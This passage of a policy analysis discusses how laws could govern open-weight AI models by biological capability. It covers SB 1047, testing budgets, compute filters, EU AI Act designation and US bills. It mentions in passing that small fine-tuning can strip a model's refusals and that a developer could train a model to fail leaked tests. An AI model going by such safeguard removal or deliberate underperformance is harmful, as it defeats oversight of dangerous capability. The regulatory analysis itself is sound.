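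The 5 June amendment to California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) narrowed the bill's coverage. It replaced the comparison with a second condition for models above 10^26 operations, that their compute had cost more than $100 million. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4×10^26 FLOP, and two years later it would have bought roughly twice as much. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator thezvi wrote that the change "severely weakens" the bill.

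The hazardous capability wording was dropped soon afterwards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, proposed ending the exemption and basing the duties on the risk of "critical harm" instead, as part of a package meant to clarify and strengthen the bill. From 2027, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could have adjusted the compute threshold but not the $100 million condition. The committee thought it conceivable that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could one day cause such harm. If that model had cost less than $100 million to train, covering it would have required a new law.

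The history is better evidence that a comparison clause is hard to pass than that one can't work. A later law could include a list of tests, an existing reference model and someone to settle disputes, all of which Wiener's version lacked.

### Running the tests

SB 1047 required developers to test their own models and certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the Assembly committee added outside audits from 2028. A developer knows its model best, but it benefits from a low score, and a company that has never worked in biology may not know how to bring out the model's full biological capability. An outside evaluator has neither problem, but needs access to the weights before release.

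Evaluators of an open-weight model also have to finish before the developer uploads the files. The April draft of SB 1047 was looser, letting a developer file its certificate and test results up to 30 days after making the model public. It also excused honest mistakes about the exemption if the developer reported them within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. Neither rule would help with open weights, because other people could keep running their copies after the developer stopped its own.

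But evaluators can't test a model before it is trained. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, whose arithmetic performance was close to zero in the smaller models and rose sharply at about 2×10^22 FLOP. If laboratory troubleshooting improves in similar jumps, a developer could plan a harmless model and end up with a covered one.

The next decision is which version to test. Developers often publish several versions of a model, and others then publish thousands more. If all 80,000 modified Llama models had to take a test that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, it would produce about 4,000 false alarms from that family alone. Compute is a poor guide to which modifications matter. The Assembly committee's 2024 analysis compared a leaked, possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4 with OpenAI's statement that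 fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The fine-tuning figure is one 65-millionth of the training figure. Changing a model's behaviour is not the same as giving it new skills in biology, but a few examples can be enough to make it stop refusing requests.

It therefore makes sense to test the original model once, in the most capable form that evaluators can produce, and treat small modifications as covered by that test. The original developer should test again when it adds something new, such as better tools or a different kind of training. A company that publishes a version with substantial further training in biology should also have to test it, however little compute that training used.

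### How much fine-tuning, and at whose cost

In a worst-case test, the evaluator could always train the model a little longer. SB 1047 tried to address this by requiring developers to describe their procedures, including fine-tuning by outsiders and a safety margin, in enough detail for others to repeat them. But it set no minimum amount of training, so a developer could stop while the score still looked harmless. A law or a regulator would have to set that minimum.

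One possible testing budget is the million dollars that Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker against gpt-oss would have. At 2 dollars an hour, it pays for 500,000 hours on H100 chips, about a quarter of the hours OpenAI reported for training the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would be about as much as the original training cost. An attacker's budget is no smaller when the model is small, so setting the testing budget as a percentage of the original compute would leave small models less thoroughly tested for no good reason. At 1%, the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model would spend only about 8,000 dollars.

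Evaluators could test models in stages. They would first remove a model's refusals, give it a browser and run written tests, which is cheap. Only models that came close to the capability threshold would then go through expensive biology training. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of gpt-oss-120b's gain in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser.

Besides compute, an evaluator has to pay for biologists to write and grade questions, private test material, and secure computers for a model that it has deliberately made more dangerous. Under SB 1047, developers would have paid for all their own testing, plus fees limited to the state's reasonable administrative costs. These costs are small for a company that has spent $100 million on compute, but they could be the largest item in the budget of a start-up that has distilled an 8-billion-parameter model.

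### When a test leaks or becomes too easy

Test questions get into training data when people publish or discuss them online. A model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out, and the inflated score may trigger legal duties for its developer. Leaks can also help a developer avoid those duties, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to get them wrong while leaving its other knowledge of biology intact.

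Private questions reduce both problems, especially if evaluators replace some of them each year and compare scores on old and new ones. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, drawn from unpublished procedures, is a useful example. A law also needs a rule for tests that are no longer reliable. SB 1047 had a partial one, which barred a developer from relying on an exemption if it had overlooked a weakness in its testing that a comparable developer, or a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had already identified.

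A test can also become saturated, meaning that nearly all new models do well on it. On WMDP-Bio, for example, a trigger at 80% would cover three of the four open models that Meta compared and would not show which of them is best at practical work. The regulator would then need a harder test with a new trigger score. To set that score, it could give both tests to a group of older models and choose the score that divides them in the same way as the old trigger.

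When most models pass a test, the questions may be too easy, or the models may really have acquired a dangerous skill. Easy questions should be replaced, but if the skill is real, the trigger should cover most models, even if that is inconvenient. A regulator with a small staff will be tempted to blame the questions every time. Raising the bar because staff are limited would turn a fixed standard into a moving one, which the AI Act already has.

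### Judging open weights by what others could extract

A model's score at release understates what others can do with its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that someone with enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning. It was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. A closed model can be judged as its provider runs it, with monitoring and refusals in place. An open model should therefore count as crossing the same danger threshold at a lower level of capability at release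 than a closed one.

Tse and colleagues list four kinds of people who might use the weights: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the model's developer. The last group matters even if it is small, because one member can remove the safeguards and release a version that ordinary users can download.

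They leave the size of the reduction to an overall judgement, which includes how well society could cope with misuse. Suppose a regulator treats a closed model as dangerous once it scores 50% on a private biology test, and evaluators usually gain 15 points by fine-tuning similar open models. The equivalent threshold for an open model as released would be 35%. If evaluators have already fine-tuned the model in question, they can compare its score after fine-tuning directly with 50%. Lowering the threshold as well would count the 15 points twice. Any further reduction would need another reason, such as that nobody can monitor or recall the copies.

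When a model refuses to answer test questions, measuring the capability that can be extracted from it is better than lowering the threshold score. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on OpenAI's long biology questions, so it would have fallen below any sensible threshold.

Unlike a compute threshold, a rule of this kind would also reward developers for keeping hazardous material out of the training data. It is harder to teach a model material it never learned than to undo the training that makes a model refuse to share it. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge relevant to biological risk. One method they cite used less than 1% of the model's training compute, though it threw out many harmless documents. However, filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information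 that a user gives it, so evaluators should test it with documents and a browser.

The framework is voluntary and covers only models that approach or match the frontier in areas relevant to risk. This is better than comparing models overall, because it would include a small model with outstanding biology skills. For models well below the frontier, Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. The framework's scope therefore moves with the frontier, as the AI Act's does. They partly recognise this problem and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change.

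### Screening a thousand releases

Any test makes mistakes, and their effect depends on how rare dangerous models are. Take 1,000 open releases, of which 10 are truly dangerous. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the dangerous models, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it clears 95% of the harmless ones. If evaluators test everything:

dangerous models flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9

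harmless models flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

share of flagged models that are dangerous: 9 ÷ 58.5 ≈ 15%

The test flags about 58 models, and roughly 49 of them are harmless. Although the test is accurate, harmless releases are 99 times as common as dangerous ones, so most flags are false even if the test wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless ones.

Now suppose that a low compute threshold comes first, and that it leaves 100 releases, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones:

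dangerous models flagged: 9 × 0.90 = 8.1

harmless models flagged: 91 × 0.05 = 4.55

share of flagged models that are dangerous: 8.1 ÷ 12.65 ≈ 64%

| | Test all 1,000 | Compute filter first |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,000 | 100 |
| Models flagged | About 58 | About 13 |
| Dangerous models among them | 9 | About 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 64% |
| Dangerous models that escape | 1 | About 2 |

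The filter cuts the number of tests by 90% and the false alarms by about as much, but it leaves roughly one more dangerous model unexamined, and a single missed model might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Whether the filter is worth using also depends on what happens after a model is flagged. If a flag only leads to a second, more careful test, 49 false alarms are tolerable. If it stops a developer from publishing, they seriously harm research, and the case for the filter is much stronger.

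The filter also makes testing affordable. If a full worst-case evaluation costs 1 million dollars, testing all 1,000 models would cost 1 billion dollars, and testing only the filtered group would cost 100 million. Giving the filtered group a cheap written test first, then fully evaluating only the 13 models that the test flagged, would cost about 13 million dollars plus the cost of the written tests.

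The most doubtful assumption is that nine of the ten dangerous models are above the filter, because critics of compute thresholds expect distillation to produce dangerous models with little compute. If only five were above it, the test would flag about nine models, four or five of them dangerous, and miss more than half of the dangerous models. A filter at 10^24 FLOP would exclude every student model the size of Llama 3 8B. That seems acceptable today, given how poorly such models do in science, but it may not remain so. The regulator could test a random sample of models below the filter each year and lower the filter if any came near the bar.

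Nobody knows the real error rates either, because measuring the sensitivity of a biology test would require a set of models already known to be dangerous, and no such set exists. The 90% and 95% figures here are illustrative, and real tests may be less accurate.

### Small developers, weak scores and unpredictable rules

Small developers have good reason to fear a rule based on capability. Many have no biologists, and a worst-case evaluation could cost more than the model did. Legislators have taken this concern seriously. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if developers with few resources, or far behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general could not have extended the rules to those developers without a new law.

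Public institutes could do the testing instead. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated GLM-5.2 after its release, so the main change would be to test models earlier. An institute could build its private questions and fine-tuning methods once and use them on every model, which no start-up could do. This would also be safer, because requiring every developer to produce the most dangerous version of its own model would put many such versions on poorly protected computers.

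The workload looks manageable only with a filter. If the 100 filtered releases came in a single year, the institute would have to test about two models a week, compared with 19 a week for all 1,000. It would need a deadline, perhaps a few weeks, after which the developer could publish unless the institute had found a problem. Without a deadline, slow testing would amount to a ban. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which shows that a short delay is practical. A foreign developer with no business in the country could still ignore the institute, just as it could ignore a compute threshold.

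Sceptics would object that a test score is weak evidence of uplift, citing Active Site's trial, in which strong models gave novices no measurable help with the core tasks. This is a strong argument against banning a model because of its score, but a weaker one against using the score to choose which models to test further, since compute is an even less direct measure of what people can do in a laboratory. If the first stage only triggers more testing, a misleading score wastes time and money.

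Regulators could also check whether the scores predict how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. The regular laboratory trials that Righetti proposes could include models just above and just below the cutoff score. If novices did no better with the higher-scoring models, the cutoff would be too low or the test would be measuring the wrong thing. One trial is too small to settle this, but several with the same design might.

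Unpredictability is harder to fix. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before buying any chip time, but learns its biology score only after spending the money. The regulator can reduce this uncertainty by publishing the types of test, the threshold score and the fine-tuning budget in advance, and by testing partly trained versions on request. It can also offer a safe harbour like the one in SB 1047, exempting a model from full evaluation if it scores below an already cleared open model on every listed test. The comparison would have to be between fine-tuned versions, because a model that refuses questions could otherwise look weaker than it is.

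The rule would still surprise some developers, most often those whose models scored near the cutoff. It would burden them less if duties began at release rather than during training, and if they could still offer a flagged model through their own servers while evaluators examined it. A start-up whose business depends on publishing weights would lose more from waiting for the evaluation than a company that sells access. This burden would fall on few developers only if the compute filter and the first-stage test worked well.

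## Designation of individual models by a regulator

A regulator can also decide about models one at a time, which avoids the need for a rule that covers every dangerous model in advance. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission this power, called designation. The developer of a designated model has the same duties as the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, however little compute it used. No US law has an equivalent, although a federal bill from July 2026 would let the government restrict individual models above 10^26 FLOP. Designation works less well for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers don't have to announce a sub-threshold model in advance and the Commission will usually learn of it after the weights are public.

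### The EU procedure

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if the European Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. Under Article 52(4), the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists (European Commission, *Article 52*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026). It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII.

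Article 52(1) contains a similar power, which the guidelines apply when a provider has broken its duty to notify the Commission of a model. The provider's duties then date from when the model acquired high-impact capabilities, and the Commission may fine the provider. The developer of a sub-threshold model normally has no duty to notify, so the Commission would designate the model under Article 52(4), and the developer's duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of the decision.

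A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after each decision to keep it. The provider must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the last decision. A new laboratory trial that found no uplift would be a good reason. A provider might also argue that the best models have moved so far ahead that its own is no longer equivalent to them. If the Commission accepted that, the duties that come with designation would end even though the model was as dangerous as before.

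Annex XIII lists seven criteria.

| Criterion | How it applies to a small open model |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Counts against designation |
| Quality or size of the training data | Could cover data rich in biology, or text from a strong teacher |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Below the threshold by definition |
| Types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example | Relevant if a general model also handles DNA or protein sequences |
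| Benchmarks and capability evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | The natural place for biology tests |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Hard to measure, since nobody has to register to use downloaded weights |
| Number of registered end users | Hard to measure for the same reason |

The Act doesn't rank these criteria. The European Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. If those capabilities can decide a designation, the result of a biology evaluation presumably can too. The Commission can also amend Annex XIII through a delegated act, so it could add a criterion for dangerous knowledge or open release without a new law. The internal note of early 2026 suggests that this is not a priority.

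### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, and its lead adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90, the panel may alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about concrete risks. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, so besides reporting a high test score, it would probably need to explain who could misuse the model and how.

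The Commission can designate a model without an alert from the independent panel, and it can decline to act on one. An alert would help, because few officials are virologists and an independent panel is harder to accuse of targeting a particular company or country. Outsiders can write to the AI Office through its new complaint and whistleblower tools, but these are meant for suspected breaches of the Act, and the developer of a dangerous model below the compute threshold may not have breached it.

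### Whether "equivalent" covers a model behind the frontier

On a narrow reading, Article 51 requires a model's capabilities to equal those of the most advanced models. On that reading, the Commission could not designate an open model that is dangerous in biology but well behind them overall.

The wording also allows the Commission to designate a model for equivalent impact, which gives it more discretion. In published answers, the Commission describes systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", and lists lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons among its examples. A model could have that impact even if it is poor at mathematics and coding. Open weights strengthen the case for designation, since a weaker model without a closed provider's controls might do as much harm in practice as a stronger model with them.

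A provider could reply that "impact" means reach in the market, since two of the Annex XIII criteria are based on user numbers, and that the Act's definition of systemic risk ties it to high-impact capabilities. The recitals, which explain the Act's aims but are not binding, give some support to the broader view. Under one recital, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, *Chapter V*, thresholds and benchmarks could take account of how a developer will place a model on the market, which would seem to include publishing its weights.

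The same recital describes designation as a tool for models equivalent to those above the compute threshold. That standard is easier to meet than equivalence to the most advanced models. Kimi K2.5 is below the EU threshold but roughly matches GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates is above it. The Commission could make a good case for designating Kimi K2.5 on general ability alone.

But this reading is hard to reconcile with the exemption for models above the threshold that are no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission exempted such a model and then designated an equally capable one below the threshold, the provider of the second model would have a strong complaint about unequal treatment.

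Designation therefore looks workable for large models that are below the compute threshold but near the frontier, and doubtful for a model such as Meta's CWM, which matches experts on written virology questions but is far behind the frontier in general ability. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a tool that only designs proteins.

The Commission could settle some of this by publishing how it would judge equivalence. It could draw on six reports on classifying models, including the study by Erben and colleagues, produced by a pool of experts assembled by its in-house research body, the Joint Research Centre (2025).

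### No confirmed designation so far

The Commission does not seem to have confirmed the designation of any model under Article 52(4) by mid-October 2026. It must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, though it may protect trade secrets and confidential information.

In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. It did so because ChatGPT search has about 159 million users a month in the EU, far above that law's threshold. This decision could be confused with a designation under the AI Act, but it did not classify the models behind ChatGPT under that Act.

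The AI Office's early enforcement has focused elsewhere. In October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to its August requests for information, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests, which also went to Chinese companies, do not imply that anyone broke the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the large laboratories as the likely first cases.

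### What US law has instead

No regulator in California or New York can bring an individual model under the state's law. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers SB 53 covers. The law still provides for yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, but the first are not due until January 2027, and none seem to have appeared by mid-October 2026. If the department recommended covering smaller models, the legislature would have to pass a bill, which would probably take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

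New York's position is similar. The new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the RAISE Act, but the statute defines a frontier model. Starting in 2028, the office can recommend a different definition in its annual report. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have gone a little further by letting a state body change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost condition. At $2 per H100-hour and 50% utilisation, $100 million buys about 9×10^25 FLOP, so even a much lower compute threshold would have added few small models.

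Two federal proposals from 2026 start from the same compute threshold of 10^26. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft released in June by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would leave the definitions to Congress. From January 2028, the director of CAISI would recommend updates each year and report any gaps in the centre's legal powers. But the section would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, so the director might submit only two reports.

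The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Obernolte's bill of 22 July, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best separates models with catastrophic risk from those without it, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency, even though those gains are a reason to lower the threshold. The restriction would benefit small developers, who could be sure that no regulation would suddenly cover them.

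The July bill also contains the nearest US equivalent to designation. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a particular frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Each violation could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

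Under the July bill, an order would extend to modified versions of the model unless the Secretary decided otherwise. It would also extend to any model later trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a small model distilled from a restricted one would be covered whatever its training compute. The EU's rules for counting compute have no similar provision, and New York repealed its clause on distillation.

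The extension has two large gaps. It would not apply to student models trained before the order, and the order would bind only the frontier developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. An independent company that had already downloaded the weights or collected the model's answers could apparently continue using them.

The July bill might also stop states from regulating models below the 10^26 threshold. It would bar them from imposing new disclosure, outside audit or incident reporting requirements on AI developers for catastrophic risk. The bar would cover AI models of any size, while the federal duties would apply only to frontier models. A state could still pass general laws that did not target AI developers, but it could not require the developer of an 8-billion-parameter model to publish a biology evaluation.

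| Law or proposal | Who can act on its coverage | What they can do | Can they bring in one sub-threshold model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Change the threshold, add benchmarks, amend Annex XIII, designate models | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Recommend new definitions yearly | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Recommend changes yearly from 2028 | No |
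| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | State body | Reset the compute threshold from 2027 | No |
| June 2026 federal draft | Director of CAISI | Recommend new definitions yearly from 2028 | No |
| July 2026 federal bill | Under Secretary and Secretary of Commerce | Raise the thresholds; restrict individual frontier models | Only a model derived from a restricted frontier model |

### A worrying model, three months after release

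Suppose a company outside the EU publishes the weights of a model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP on 1 March 2027, under a licence that allows almost any use. Because the model is open-source and below the threshold, the company needs only the copyright policy and the training summary. It doesn't need a representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have nobody there to contact.

On 1 June, outside evaluators report that a fine-tuned version does as well on biology tests as closed models whose developers restrict answers about pathogens. The AI Office can download the weights and check this without the company's help. The designation takes effect on 1 October, seven months after release, if repeating the tests takes a month, the scientific panel needs another month to prepare an alert, and the Commission then spends two months hearing the company and drafting its decision.

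Article 52(4) sets no deadline, so these intervals are guesses and may be optimistic. Open models usually lag closed models by four to eight months, so by 1 October 2027 other developers may have published open models at least as good.

The company has the full systemic-risk duties from the date of designation. It also loses the open-source exemptions, so it must write technical documentation and appoint an EU representative. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict access to the EU market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

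Designation is probably most useful for later versions of a model, which the guidelines treat as the same model. If the company adds reinforcement learning or better tools and plans to release the update in December, it has to assess the update's risks before publishing it. A model from a new pre-training run would fall outside the designation, and the Commission would have to start the designation process again. The company could avoid the duties this way, but it would have to pay for the new run.

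The Commission can also make the model harder to get by requiring the company to take down its download page and stop offering the model through its own servers. The Act's powers over general-purpose models apply to providers, so a website hosting copies uploaded by others would remove them only voluntarily or under some other law. Large hosts and cloud companies would probably cooperate, since few would want to keep offering a model that the Commission had named as a systemic risk. Their cooperation would deter casual users and most businesses.

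Designation would do little about copies that people had already made. Seven months is plenty of time for anyone seriously interested to download the files, remove the refusals and share the result. Under the one-third rule, a person who fine-tunes a copy on biology would take on the full duties only by using more than about 1.7×10^24 FLOP. That much compute would cost roughly $1.9 million at the earlier prices, and useful biology training could cost far less.

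A company that sells to European customers has reason to fear a fine, but one with no European business could ignore the decision. No existing US law would apply to the model at any point in this timeline. The July bill would help only if the company had distilled the model from a frontier model that the Secretary of Commerce had already restricted, and had worked with the frontier model's developer.

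### Flexibility and its costs

The main advantage of designation is that officials can consider facts that no simple rule combines. A middling biology score may matter more if the weights are public, the model refuses no requests and a cheap search tool supplies the knowledge it lacks. Officials can also respond to unexpected developments, such as a new training method that makes small models much better at laboratory planning.

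This flexibility creates uncertainty for developers, who cannot predict what officials will decide months after release. The Act limits the harm, because a designated developer has no additional duties for the period before it learns of the decision. For open-weight models, this protection is also a weakness. A developer that publishes first and tests later faces no penalty under Article 52(4), and the duties begin only after the weights are public. The prospect of designation might still encourage some developers to test early, particularly once the Commission has used the power.

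Sceptics object that written tests are weak evidence of uplift. This objection would be serious if the Commission withdrew a model from the market, but it has less force against the basic duties, which mostly require the provider to investigate further. The evidence is also easier to contest for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the provider, its critics and independent laboratories can all repeat the tests on the same files. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond, according to an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

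When the Commission adds an open model to its public list because of the model's biological capability, it also tells people with bad intentions which files to look for. The extra harm may be small, because evaluators who publish their results do the same, but it is a reason to persuade the main hosts to remove the files before announcing a decision.

Staffing may be the tightest constraint. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, or more than five for each member of the unit, which also has to deal with the models above 10^25. In practice, the unit would depend on outside evaluators to flag sub-threshold models. Models that SecureBio or SaferAI tested would face designation, while equally dangerous ones might go unnoticed. In the US, the June federal draft would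 authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which could pay for a good deal of testing, but CAISI would still have no power to cover a small model that did badly.

The Commission could remove some of the delay by adopting a biology benchmark in a delegated act under Article 51. Providers would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks of their model meeting the benchmark, or of learning that it would. Their duties would start as soon as the model met the benchmark, which for most models would be before release. The Commission could still designate models that the benchmark missed. But it would have to justify a fixed score for biology under a law whose general standard changes with the most advanced models, and a developer that never ran the test might not know that it had to notify the Commission.
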